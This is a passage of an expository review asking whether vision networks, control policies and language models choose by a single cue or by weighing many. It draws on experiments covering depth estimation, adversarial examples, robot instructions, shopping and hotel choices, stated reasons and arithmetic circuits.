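Here f is the camera's focal length in pixels, H is the car's real height and h is its height in the picture. Y is the camera's height above the road, and y is the distance in the picture from the horizon down to where the wheels touch the road. Suppose f is 700 pixels and H and Y are both 1.5 metres. If the car appears 70 pixels tall and its wheels touch the road 70 pixels below the horizon, both formulas give a distance of 15 metres.

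To test four published networks, the researchers pasted cars and other objects into road photographs, in 1,862 combinations of object and scene, and varied each object's vertical position and size separately. Changing only the vertical position changed the estimated distance roughly as it should, but changing only the size had no effect on any of the four networks' estimates.

Size may still have had a minor role. Most of the networks' estimates were slightly too high or too low when only the position changed, but not when position and size changed together. A cue that has no effect by itself can therefore still influence how a network responds to another cue.

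These networks judged distance almost entirely by an object's vertical position in the image. This was a reasonable cue on the roads they were trained for, because it works even when an object's size is unknown, and the camera was fixed to a car at a constant height. It works less well if the camera tilts, because the horizon then moves in the image. All four networks detected only part of this shift, which made their distance estimates less accurate.

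Mortimer and Wünsche (2023), in *How Do Vision Transformers See Depth in Single Images?*, repeated the test on a newer kind of network. It depended less on the point where an object touches the ground, but size alone still had no effect. The newer network had also trained on more varied pictures, so its design may not explain the change.

Models that answer questions about pictures use both an object's size and its height in the picture to judge how close it is. Zou and Marttinen (2026), in *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, asked eleven models which of two objects was closer to the camera. In the scenes they generated, the closer object was either smaller than the other or higher in the picture, while lighting, fog and the floor still indicated the true distances. One model, Qwen3-VL-8B, was right in 94.4% of scenes where size and position agreed with the true distance.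 Its accuracy fell to 50.2% when size was misleading and to 42.8% when position was misleading.

A rule that checked position first and size second would have got nearly all of the scenes with misleading position wrong. One model came close to this, getting only 7.4% of them right. Most of the others seem to have also used the remaining evidence in the scene. The larger a distant object looked, the more likely the models were to label it as the closer one. This graded response seems more like weighing several cues than stopping at a single one.

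Misleading positions hurt the performance of eight of the eleven models more than misleading sizes did. This preference for position was sensible because position is the more valid cue. In the researchers' collection of real photographs, the lower object was closer in 76.3% of pairs with a clear difference in position, and the larger object was closer in 58.1% of pairs with a clear difference in size.

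The models made mistakes even though their internal representations contained better information. Zou and Marttinen trained a simple classifier to read the order of the objects from Qwen3-VL-8B's internal representations. In scenes with misleading positions, the classifier was right 99.0% of the time and the model 42.8%. Strengthening this internal signal raised the model's accuracy to 71.4%, so the information could affect the answer but normally had too little weight. The gains were much smaller on real photographs, and some models did worse.

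The models had computed the order but let weaker cues outweigh it, so their errors come from poor weighting, not frugality. A model may represent a cue well but make little use of it, which also limits what tests of internal representations alone can show. One such test, *DepthCues* (2024), measures how well image models represent six cues that people use to judge depth.

### Pictures with 95% of their pixels missing

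A network may need very little of a picture to label it. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) took classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They blanked out each picture's pixels one at a time, always choosing the pixel whose removal least reduced the network's confidence in its original answer, until only 5% remained, or about 51 of 1,024 pixels.

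One of the classifiers correctly classified 95.2% of the full pictures and 94.8% of the reduced ones. When it was given a random 5% of the pixels, it was right 10% of the time, the same as guessing. People correctly classified 19.2% of the reduced pictures. In larger photographs from ImageNet, another network needed on average 9% of the picture to be at least 90% confident.

The experiment does not show that the classifiers ignore 95% of a picture, because 5% of the inputs can produce the full score even when a network uses all of them. Suppose a network adds up 1,000 equally weighted inputs, of which 525 each add a point for "cat" and 475 each subtract one. The total is 50. If an experimenter keeps 50 of the inputs that add a point and blanks out everything else, the total is still 50. If the 50 inputs were chosen at random, the total would favour "cat" less than two thirds of the time.

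Two other findings by Carter and colleagues are consistent with this. The classifiers were on average slightly more confident about the reduced pictures than about the full ones, as one would expect if the procedure had removed evidence against the answer. The chosen pixels also differed between networks. When a second network of the same design, trained on the same data, saw the pixels chosen for the first, it classified only 25.8% of the pictures correctly.

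A stronger test of whether the classifiers ignore the other pixels would keep the chosen 5% and fill the rest of the image with parts of a picture from another category. If the label never changed, the chosen pixels would be sufficient for the label and would also determine it when the other pixels conflicted with them.

The 51 pixels are not a search rule either, because nothing in the classifier itself picks them out and skips the others. The experimenters could find them only by starting from the full picture and running the network repeatedly. For a picture of 1,024 pixels, trying every remaining pixel at each step takes up to about 525,000 runs.

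The experiment is better evidence about which cues the networks can use. In a photograph of a pizza, the sufficient pixels were mostly on the plate and the table, and in one of a panda they included the bamboo. Such cues are valid within the collection, and new networks trained only on the reduced pictures did almost as well as those trained on full ones. But a plate is a poor guide to pizza outside the collection, however many of its pixels a network uses.

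### Thousands of tiny changes

The best-known evidence that networks depend on many inputs at once comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains them by how a weighted sum of many inputs behaves.

Suppose someone shifts every input by a small amount ε, up if its weight is positive and down if its weight is negative. Every shift then raises the score. With n inputs and an average absolute weight of m, the total change is

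change in score = ε × m × n

A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, because each pixel has three colour values. If the average absolute weight is 0.1 and each input shifts by 0.01, the score can change by 0.01 × 0.1 × 3,072, or about 3. Each input contributes a thousandth of a point on average. An input with an average weight would have to change by about 31 to have the same effect alone, which is impossible if its value must lie between 0 and 1.

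This is compensation on a large scale. If "cat" led "dog" by two points, the shifts can put "dog" ahead by one, although no single input matters much. This works only if the shifts all push in the same direction. If they were random and every weight had the same size, most would cancel out, and the typical change would be about 0.06.

Goodfellow and colleagues first tried this on a single-layer classifier that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%, though a person could still read the digits. For deep networks, they used the slope of the loss with respect to each input to choose which way to shift that input. One deep network trained on CIFAR-10 misclassified about 87% of the altered pictures, with high confidence.

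Deep networks are not as linear as this explanation assumes. A network whose neurons replace negative totals with zero behaves like a weighted sum only within small regions of the input space, and the weights change at the boundaries between regions. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that moving from a picture towards its adversarial version crosses more of these boundaries than moving in a random direction. The formula is therefore at best a rough guide for deep networks, but the experiments still show that many small changes can together reverse a choice.

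Adversarial examples do not show how many inputs decide the label of an ordinary picture, because their pixel changes form a pattern that would almost never occur by chance. They also do not rule out dependence on a single feature. When Shah and colleagues searched for a small change that would fool one of their digit-and-vehicle classifiers, 99.3% of the change fell on the digit. Such a network can weigh many of the digit's pixels against each other while ignoring the whole vehicle.

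Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, tested how accurately a network could classify photographs by simply adding up evidence from small patches. Their network, BagNet, scores each patch separately for every category and averages the scores, regardless of where the patches are. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, the correct category was among its five highest-scoring ones 87.6% of the time.

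BagNet is compensatory by design. A picture of five unconnected wheels would count as stronger evidence for a bicycle than a normal photograph of one, because the extra wheels make up for the missing frame. It also picks up odd cues, recognising a fish called the tench partly by human fingers, since anglers tend to hold up their catch for the camera.

To test whether ordinary networks also add up evidence in this way, Brendel and Bethge masked parts of a picture one at a time and then all together. If a network only sums the evidence from each part, masking the parts together has the same effect as the separate effects added up. This was nearly true of VGG-16, an older network, when the parts were more than 30 pixels apart. In deeper and more accurate networks the parts interacted more, so a sum of patches describes those networks less well. The interaction does not make them less compensatory,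 because cues can still offset one another when the rate of exchange between them varies, as it did in the small network for comparing cities.

### Policies for games and robots

Unlike an image classifier, a control policy makes a series of choices, so it can use different inputs at different moments. In the Atari game Pong, two players try to hit a ball past each other's paddles. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) mapped which parts of the screen most influenced a network that won over 95% of the time. As the ball approached, the network responded to little besides its own paddle. After it hit a winning shot, it responded almost entirely to the ball. The network therefore used few cues at any one moment but more over a whole rally.

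*Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that a good Pong player needs only the positions of the ball and its own paddle. With parts of the screen hidden, an agent trained with the paper's method played about as well as an expert demonstrator who also watched the score and the opponent's paddle.

Some Pong agents instead rely on a cue they don't need. The built-in opponent keeps its paddle level with the ball, so the paddle's height almost perfectly predicts the ball's height. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) describes agents that learned to rely on the paddle and would miss the ball if the opponent moved differently. The paddle is a poor cue, and using it saves no effort because the ball's position is just as easy to see. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) gave agents an extra reward for staying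 level with the ball, and they no longer relied on the opponent.

Engineers can also find out which inputs a policy needs and remove the others. *Identifying Important Sensory Feedback for Learning Locomotion Skills* (2023) measured how strongly each sensor reading influenced policies trained to move a robot. To recover its balance, the robot needed mainly the positions of its joints and the direction of gravity. To trot, it also needed its forward and sideways speed, and to bound, it needed all of these plus its rate of rotation. A policy given only the key readings could still get the robot up from lying on its side.

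*TransMASK* (2026) makes input selection part of training. A policy that learns from an expert's demonstrations divides a fixed total weight among its inputs, so giving more to one leaves less for the others. Weight on irrelevant inputs doesn't help the policy imitate the expert, and training tends to filter those inputs out. Like the policy with only the key sensor readings, this policy is frugal because engineers designed it to be, so it isn't evidence that ordinary training has the same effect.

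### Catching a ball

The most famous one-cue rule for movement is the gaze heuristic, which tells a person running to catch a ball to keep looking at it and adjust their speed so that the angle of gaze stays constant. *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies* (Belousov, Neumann and colleagues, 2016) discusses a related rule for a ball already in flight, in which the catcher runs so that the tangent of the angle between the ground and the line of sight increases at a constant rate.

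A little mechanics shows why this works. Ignore air resistance, and suppose the catcher is standing where the ball will land. If the ball is in the air for a time T, its height at time t is ½gt(T − t), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. If its horizontal speed is u, its horizontal distance from the catcher is u(T − t). The tangent of the angle is the height divided by the distance:

tan α = gt / 2u

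The factor T − t cancels, so the tangent increases at a constant rate. A catcher who sees that rate change is in the wrong place and can correct this without estimating the ball's speed or landing point.

Belousov and colleagues simulated a catcher that had no such rule. It estimates the positions and speeds of the ball and itself, and the uncertainty of those estimates. At every step it plans the sequence of movements that best balances the chance of a catch against the energy used, makes the first movement, and plans again. In a scenario based on an experiment with people, where the ball flew 15 metres in three seconds, the catcher's path fitted this rule and three others from the literature.

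The rules stopped fitting when the ball was too fast for the simulated catcher to reach by running sideways or backwards. The catcher then turned away from the ball and ran to where it predicted the ball would land. An experimenter who saw only the easier catches might conclude that the catcher was using a single angle, when it was combining all the information it had.

*Learning Task-Driven Control Policies via Information Bottlenecks* (2020) follows the example of the gaze heuristic and trains policies to use as little information about the state of the world as the task allows, including in a ball-catching task. Such a policy is frugal in the information its actions depend on, although it may still receive every pixel from its camera.

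### Robots that see and read

Many newer robots run on a single network that takes in camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup on the plate", and outputs movements. Several studies from 2026 examine whether these networks use both kinds of input.

*LangForce* (2026) trained one policy with instructions and another without them. Over 24 household tasks, the policy trained with instructions succeeded 47.8% of the time, compared with 44.6% for the other. The scenes were so similar to those in training that the task could usually be inferred from the image. Images were therefore nearly sufficient to match the success rate achieved with instructions, but this does not show that the policy trained with instructions ignored the instructions.

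To find out whether a control policy uses its instruction, one has to make the instruction disagree with the image. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) describes policies that carry out the task suggested by the scene even when the instruction asks for a different one. But *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) found that replacing the instruction with a random sentence lowered the success rate of all four policies it tested. Changing only a noun usually lowered it less, by an amount that depended on the task. So these four policies used the instruction, though often not every word of it.

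In other policies, the instruction has too much influence. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) reports that the words can trigger a familiar movement from training, which the policy then only adjusts to what the camera shows. In *PerturBot*, Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026) give the example of a noun that triggers the action it was paired with in training, even after someone changes the verb. A robot may also close its gripper on nothing and lift anyway.

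These failures mostly come from relying on the wrong cue. A robot that follows the scene instead of the instruction still processes thousands of pixels, and one that reacts to a noun in the instruction may combine it with much visual detail to guide its arm. Both are frugal only in the narrow sense that one source of information determines which task they perform.

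## How language models weigh attributes when they choose

Experimenters can study a language model's choices more directly than an image classifier's, because they can write the cues themselves. They describe two or more options by a few attributes, such as price and customer rating, and vary the attributes from one question to the next. They then work out how much each attribute counts from hundreds or thousands of answers. Most of these questions have no right answer, so the attributes have no validity in the sense used for the German cities. A one-cue rule would go through them in order of importance rather than validity.

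### Estimating what an attribute is worth

Researchers usually fit a logit model to the choices. The model scores each option with a weighted sum of its attributes and turns the scores into probabilities. With two options, the formula is 1 / (1 + e^−margin), the same one given earlier for language models that draw their answers at random. The fitted weights are the ones that make the observed choices most probable.

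The ratio of two weights is a trade-off rate. Suppose the fitted score for a pair of headphones is

score = 2 × stars − 0.05 × price in dollars

An extra star adds 2 points to an option's score and an extra dollar subtracts 0.05, so one star offsets 2 / 0.05 = $40. Economists call this the willingness to pay for a star. If A has four stars and costs $60, and B has five stars and costs $90, B leads by 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 points and has a 62% chance of being chosen. If B costs $100, the scores are equal, and above that price A is more likely to be chosen.

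Trade-offs may never occur even when there is a trade-off rate. If a full star were worth more than $30, and no two pairs of headphones in the shop differed in price by more than $30, price alone could never outweigh a full star.

### Shopping agents

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) estimated these rates for three models acting as shopping agents. Each model saw a mock web page with eight products in two rows of four and picked one for a typical shopper. The researchers shuffled the products' positions and randomly varied their prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and labels such as "Overall Pick".

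The logit model used the logarithm of price, so the trade-off rates are percentages. For Claude Sonnet 4, a star had a weight of 4.913 and log price had a weight of −1.623. An extra tenth of a star therefore offsets a price increase of about 35%, since e^(0.4913 / 1.623) ≈ 1.35. The table shows how much more a product with each advantage could cost and still be equally likely to be chosen.

| Advantage | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
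|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of a star more | 35% | 67% | 28% |
| Twice as many reviews | 19% | 37% | 17% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 92% | 65% | 138% |
| Top row instead of bottom row | 113% | 91% | 17% |

All three models traded price against ratings and reviews. They also responded to a product's position, even though the researchers had shuffled positions so that they were unrelated to quality. For two of the models, a place in the top row offset roughly a doubling of the price. Telling the models to ignore position did little to reduce the effect, which persisted when they received a plain text list instead of a page. Position acted more like a heavily weighted cue added to the others than one that overrode them.

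### Hotel rooms

Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, gave models 240 pairs of hotel rooms that differed in price and six other attributes. The models had to choose for a user, answering only "A" or "B" with no written reasoning. The table compares some of the estimates, in Hong Kong dollars per night, with those from an earlier study of people.

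| Attribute | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the hotel club | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Free cancellation | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |
| Wine and beer in the minibar | 325 | 304 | 165 | 226 |
| Harbour view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |

These weights are compensatory. For Gemini, an extra HK$1,200 outweighs club access, free cancellation or a harbour view alone, but not all three together, which are worth HK$1,552. The logit model fitted Gemini's choices best. Its pseudo-R², which is zero when the attributes explain nothing and approaches one when they explain every choice, was 0.92 for Gemini, 0.80 for GPT-4o and 0.63 for Llama.

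The weight of an attribute depended on how the prompt described it. When the researchers cut the mention of the club serving breakfast and evening cocktails, the estimated value of club access fell by about half for every model. A longer description of the harbour view, with sunsets and famous people's boats, nearly doubled the view's estimated value for Gemini and more than quadrupled it for the other two models. A logit model's estimate of an attribute's importance may therefore partly reflect the appeal or length of its description.

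Smaller models showed no such trade-offs. Llama 3.2 3B always chose the first room, whatever its attributes, which is a one-cue policy based on an irrelevant cue, position.

Estimates of willingness to pay can also become meaningless when a model stops responding to price, because the calculation divides by the weight on price and the result grows without limit as that weight approaches zero. When the prompt described a business traveller whose company was paying for everything, Gemini's estimated willingness to pay for club access rose to HK$92,562 a night.

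### When one attribute seems to decide

The opposite happened when the user was a student who wanted to travel "as budget-friendly as possible". Gemini chose the cheaper room every time, and the other two models did so in more than 95% of pairs. Reusens and colleagues could not fit a logit model to Gemini's choices because raising the weight on price always improved the fit slightly, so no finite weight was best.

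Gemini's behaviour matches a one-cue rule, although the user had largely asked for such a rule. It is less clear whether the behaviour also matches take-the-best, because only choices between rooms with the same price could show whether the model went on to a second attribute. A fifth of randomly paired rooms should have the same price.

In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) found a pattern that looks like take-the-best in models that had not been told to use it. They had 17 models browse the pages of two similar products in an online shop and put the better one in the cart. In some trials, they added a nudge to one of the pages, such as "This product is a best seller!" With ordinary pairs, most models strongly favoured the product with the higher rating, and price had a smaller effect. When the researchers chose pairs with equal ratings, the effect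 of price grew sharply in many models. When they made the prices equal too, nudges had their largest effect. For OpenAI's o3, a nudge made a product more likely to be chosen by 8 percentage points in ordinary pairs, 19 with equal ratings and 48 with equal ratings and prices.

Cherep and colleagues suggest that the agents use "hierarchical decision rules", choosing by price when ratings don't settle the choice. But a weighted sum can produce the same pattern. Suppose that having the higher rating adds 3 to a product's margin over its rival and having the lower rating subtracts 3, while having the lower price adds 1.5 and having the higher price subtracts 1.5. The logit formula then gives the effects in the last column, in percentage points.

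| Effect on the chance of selection | o4 Mini | GPT-5 Mini | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher rating | 81 | 74 | 81 |
| Lower price, ordinary pairs | 12 | 16 | 17 |
| Lower price, equal ratings | 56 | 50 | 64 |

Price has the same weight in both of the last two rows, but it has little effect when the ratings differ because they have already pushed the probability close to 0% or 100%, where another 1.5 points hardly changes it. When the ratings are equal, the same 1.5 points move the probability away from 50%, where it is most sensitive.

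Under a strict one-cue rule, price has no effect when ratings differ. Yet 13 of the 17 models significantly preferred the cheaper product in ordinary pairs, which counts against such a rule unless many of those pairs had equal ratings. Claude Sonnet 4 also fits the hierarchy poorly because its preference for the cheaper product was weaker with equal ratings (20 points) than in ordinary pairs (33 points), and nudges shifted its choices by 37 points even in ordinary pairs.

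Another finding is closer to take-the-best, which ignores how far one option leads another on a cue. In a separate experiment that varied the size of the gaps, even doubling the price had only a modest effect on most models. Small differences were often enough to affect the choice, and larger ones added little. Tallying also ignores the size of a lead, so this result does not specifically support a one-cue rule.

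Position was again the clearest case of a single deciding cue. GPT-4.1 Nano was about 90 percentage points more likely to choose whichever product it viewed first, and neither ratings nor prices had a significant effect on its choice.

### Price and quality in different contexts

Take-the-best has a fixed cue order, and a simple weighted sum has fixed weights. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) tested whether the context of a purchase changes how models treat price and quality. Twelve models chose between a standard product and a better, more expensive one. Some prompts suggested buying for pleasure, such as a treat after a small reward, and others a routine purchase. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium product when the prompt suggested pleasure.

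The researchers estimated sensitivity to price and quality for ten of the models, and all ten responded to both in the expected direction. Doubling the ratio of the premium price to the standard price lowered premium choices by an average of 15 percentage points, and doubling the corresponding quality ratio raised them by 44 points. These models therefore traded price against quality instead of choosing on one attribute alone.

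The researchers were testing a theory that people become more sensitive to quality and less sensitive to price when they think of a purchase as a pleasure. Only 26% of the model and context combinations showed both changes. In the others, the context still usually shifted the choice, but not through the predicted change in weights.

In the seven open models whose scores the researchers pooled for this test, the context shifted the margin between the two products' scores less when the model already had a strong preference without any context. If the context simply added a fixed bonus to the premium product's score, the shift would be the same in every question. A sum with fixed weights and a fixed bonus may predict many of these choices, but it does not describe how the models produce the scores.

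### What a good fit leaves open

A logit model can fit choices well even if the chooser never adds up the attributes. Simulations by Atun and colleagues showed that picking one attribute at random for each decision can produce the same estimated weights as using a weighted average.

Pooling different kinds of choices can have a similar effect. Suppose a model chose toothpaste entirely by rating and washing machines entirely by price. A logit model fitted to both sets of choices would give positive weight to good ratings and low prices, although no choice involved a trade-off. The estimates from Allouah and colleagues pool eight product categories, so they cannot rule this out. The hotel study avoids this particular problem because it fits each combination of model and prompt separately, and every choice is between rooms in the same hotel.

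A simpler test by Allouah and colleagues gives another reason for caution. All the listings on the page were identical except that one had a rating a tenth of a star higher. Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better listing about 71% of the time and GPT-4.1 about 85%. With eight listings and the weights from the main experiment, the logit formula predicts less than 25% for either model. The formula treats anything its weights don't explain as noise, and there may be much less noise when the listings are otherwise identical. A rule that considers the rating only when everything more important is equal would also pick the higher-rated listing more often in this test than in the main experiment. The fitted weights alone are not enough to decide between these explanations.

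The obvious next step is to fit a one-cue rule to the same choices and see whether it predicts new ones better. No published study seems to have done this with an ordinary language model. The closest, *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026), used Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 trained to predict people's choices in 160 psychology experiments. Three of the researchers had helped to train Centaur. It chose between pairs of products with up to five cues of known validity. An automated system started with take-the-best and tallying as theories of Centaur's choices, then repeatedly designed new experiments and rewrote whichever theory did worse.

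Both final theories matched Centaur's choices much better than take-the-best or tallying did. In one of them, the chooser checks the cues in order of validity, and each cue has some chance of ending the search, which is higher if the options differ more on that cue. If no cue ends the search, the chooser decides by a weighted sum of all the cues. This theory also predicted people's choices in ten other experiments better than take-the-best did. But Centaur was trained to imitate people, so its choices are weak evidence of how other language models choose.

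Methods for testing ordinary models already exist. Peltola, Jokinen and Kaski (2019), in *Probabilistic Formulation of the Take The Best Heuristic*, rewrote take-the-best so that it assigns a probability to each choice, which allows a fair comparison with a logit model. They also extended it to graded cues by learning how large a difference must be to count. *An analysis of machine learning approaches for enhancing decision-making* (2026) describes a similar rule, the lexicographic semiorder, which bases the choice on a single attribute but ignores differences below a threshold. Under such a rule, ratings of 4.5 and 4.4 stars might count as a tie, so the choice would depend on price.

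### The reason a model gives

Researchers could also ask the model which attribute was most important. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, compared the attribute a model named with the one that appeared to drive its choice. Their questions described two drugs, policies or software products by four attributes, each rated low, medium or high. Each option was better than the other on at least one attribute. They tested four model families, with and without written reasoning before the answer.

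For each language model and topic, the researchers fitted a logit model to the choices in 400 problems and tested it on 100 new ones. The logit model predicted 80.4% of the new choices, compared with 69.2% for a sum with equal weights and 63.4% for a rule that counted the attributes favouring each option. They did not test a one-attribute rule. In two cases for which they published the relative weights, the language models traded attributes off against each other. When Qwen3-14B chose policies, effectiveness had 40% of the total weight, compliance and safety 22% each, and ease of implementation 16%. If the options differ by the same amount on each attribute, any two of the other attributes together outweigh effectiveness or nearly equal it.

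When the researchers replaced one of the drug attributes with an irrelevant one, such as the symmetry of the packaging, the irrelevant attribute appeared to determine the choice in less than 2% of cases.

To find which attribute drove a choice, the researchers multiplied each attribute's weight by the difference between the options on that attribute. The driver was the attribute that contributed most to the option the logit model predicted. The language model named this attribute 61.0% of the time. At most three of the four attributes can favour the chosen option, so guessing among those would be right at least a third of the time, which makes the result less impressive.

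Some of the mismatches were close calls between two attributes. The named attribute differed from the driver in 42.0% of cases when the largest contribution in favour of the chosen option was barely ahead of the second largest, compared with 11.0% when it was far ahead. But in 314 cases where the two attributes differed, removing the apparent driver from the prompt changed the choice more often (59.2% of the time) than removing the named attribute did (36.0%). Some of these changes would have occurred anyway, because the models often gave different answers to repeated versions of the same problem.

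Even an accurate answer would not show that the model decided for one reason. The prompt told the models to give "the single most important attribute", so they could not report a combination. A model that adds up unequal weighted attributes can still name the largest term. Suppose drug A is one level better on safety, adherence and durability, which add 1.2, 0.9 and 0.8 to its margin, and drug B is one level better on efficacy, which subtracts 2. A wins by 0.9, and a model that picks A and names safety correctly reports the largest contribution in A's favour. Take-the-best would instead pick B, because efficacy is the most important attribute and B is better on it.

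### Reporting several weights

Models can do somewhat better when allowed to report all their weights. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo. Each character had random weights, positive or negative, for five attributes. The models saw 50 of each character's choices but never the weights.

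On new pairs, the weights that best explained the models' choices correlated strongly with the ones the researchers had set (0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini). Five weights drawn at random in this way are noncompensatory only once in 64 draws on average, so nearly all of the characters made trade-offs, and the models had learned to make them too. Language models can therefore learn from a few dozen examples to choose as a weighted sum would, but this result doesn't show that they do so without such training.

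The researchers then asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The correlation between the reported weights and the weights the models used was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. Guesses by the untrained versions had correlations of only 0.10 and −0.01 with those weights, so the reports did not come from common sense about what people want in a condo. After further training on examples of correct reports, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. They also rose for choices in which the models used weights they had not been trained to use. Plunkett and colleagues did not test whether the models were examining their own processing, and the training could have taught them to describe their preferences without doing so.

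A correlation of 0.54 means that the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights. The reports are useful evidence about which attributes matter, but they are too imprecise to show whether the largest weight exceeds the sum of the others.

### Reasoning before the choice

When a model reasons in writing before it answers, the reasoning becomes part of the input for every later forward pass, so it can influence the choice, unlike an explanation given afterwards. If a model writes that it will compare ratings, finds a difference and picks the higher-rated product, the text may be the decision process, which would then be a one-cue rule.

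In Freedman and Toni's study, three of the four model families named the attribute that appeared to drive their choices more often in all three topics when they reasoned first. For GPT-5-nano choosing software, the rate rose from 37% to 55%. In the fourth family, Ministral, the rate fell. Sun and colleagues found that reasoning can also change the choices themselves. It made two of four Qwen models more sensitive to context. When the prompt explicitly told the shopper to focus on the experience of using the product or on the practical side of buying it, all four models adjusted their sensitivity to price and quality as the theory predicts, but only when they reasoned first.

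The argument does not apply to models that answer without reasoning. Freedman and Toni's prompt asked for the choice and then the attribute, as in "A. Safety", so these models gave their choice before naming the attribute.

Even when the reasoning comes first, the full description of both options is still in the model's input when it answers. An attribute that the reasoning never mentions can affect the choice directly, or by influencing which attributes the reasoning mentions. The prompt can also shape the reasoning. Allouah and colleagues told their shopping agents to explain how each product performed on their main criteria, which could lead a model to weigh several attributes.

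An experimenter can test in two steps whether reasoning that cites one attribute reflects a one-cue decision. First, the experimenter keeps the written reasoning fixed, changes the attributes it does not mention, and checks whether the final answer changes. Second, the experimenter lets the model reason again from scratch about the altered options. If neither step ever changes the choice, even when all the other attributes favour the rejected option, the choices are noncompensatory and the stated reason is a good guide to them. If the choice changes only in the second step, the other attributes affect it through the reasoning, and the model compared more than one attribute to reach the single reason in the final text.

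## "Bags of heuristics" inside language models

When a language model answers with a single word, researchers can record what each part of the network computes and change one part at a time, so they don't have to infer its method from its choices. Arithmetic suits this work because researchers can compare the network with an exact procedure. To subtract 68 from 226, a schoolchild goes column by column, borrowing a ten to get 16 − 8 = 8 in the ones column, then a hundred to get 11 − 6 = 5 in the tens column. One hundred remains, so the answer is 158.

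In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) asked whether language models use a general procedure like this one. They studied four models and concluded that the models instead use a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules that each respond to a pattern in the numbers and favour the answers that fit it.

### Finding the parts that do the arithmetic

Most of their results come from Llama 3-8B. Each of its layers has attention heads, which copy information from one position in the text to another, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block of neurons that then processes each position separately. Every whole number up to 1,000 is a single item in the model's vocabulary, so "226 − 68 =" enters the model as four items, without the separate digits that a schoolchild would work through.

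To find the parts responsible, the researchers swapped activations between problems. They ran the model on another problem, such as 21 + 17, and stored the output of every component. Then they ran it on 226 − 68, replaced the output of one component with the stored one, and measured how far the model's answer moved from 158 towards 38:

effect = ½ × [(P\*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P\*(158)) / P\*(158)]

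P is the probability of an answer before the swap, and P\* is the probability after it. If a swap raises the probability of 38 from 1% to 3% and lowers the probability of 158 from 80% to 40%, the effect is ½ × (2 + 1) = 1.5. A component that plays no part in the calculation has an effect near zero.

Just six attention heads were enough for addition, subtraction and division, while multiplication needed 20. Three heads used in all four operations copied the first number, the operator and the second number to the last position, where the MLPs in the second half of the network produced the answer.

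The researchers call the set of responsible components a circuit. To check it, they replaced the output of everything outside the circuit with its average over many arithmetic problems. On a scale from 0 (every component averaged) to 1 (the intact model), the circuit scored 0.96. This figure is based on the right answer's score relative to the highest score, not on the share of problems the circuit got right. The test used only problems that the intact model had solved.

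Repeating the swaps with single neurons narrowed the circuit further. In each layer of the second half, the model needed only about 200 neurons, or 1.5%, to produce correct answers. That is about 3,200 neurons over 16 layers for each operation.

### From 226 − 68 to 158

Nikankin and colleagues then plotted how active each of these neurons was for different pairs of numbers. One neuron was highly active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of answers in that range. Others responded to results with a certain last digit or remainder after division. Some responded to only one of the two numbers, for example when it was even. These often passed information to later neurons instead of raising the scores of answers directly.

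It takes a few such neurons together to determine the answer. The table shows how this could work with four patterns, each of which adds one point to every answer that fits it. The first pattern comes from Llama 3-8B, while the others and all the point values are made up for the example.

| Pattern | 158 | 157 | 168 | 148 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result between 150 and 180 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Result between 130 and 160 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
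| Result ends in 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Result is even | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The researchers classified 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operation as following at least one pattern of this kind. Their criterion was fairly lenient. If a pattern covered 500 problems, they took the 500 problems on which the neuron was most active (or, for some patterns, the 500 on which it most strongly promoted the right answer) and required at least 60% of them to fit the pattern. They also drew up the list of patterns after looking at the neurons, and they acknowledge that people may see the patterns they find easiest to recognise.

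Disabling neurons gave better evidence that the patterns matter. When the researchers switched off all the neurons with a given pattern, accuracy on problems that fitted the pattern fell by an average of 29%, from an initial 95%. Accuracy fell less on other problems. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 neurons per layer whose patterns fitted the problem reduced accuracy to almost zero.

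### Narrow rules in a compensatory sum

A single neuron in the bag resembles a frugal rule because it responds to one property of the problem and ignores the rest. But the network combines many of these rules rather than following only the best one. Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that an MLP neuron multiplies its activation by one fixed list of numbers and adds the result to a running total, from which the model later computes the score of every possible answer. Evidence from some neurons can therefore offset opposing evidence from others.

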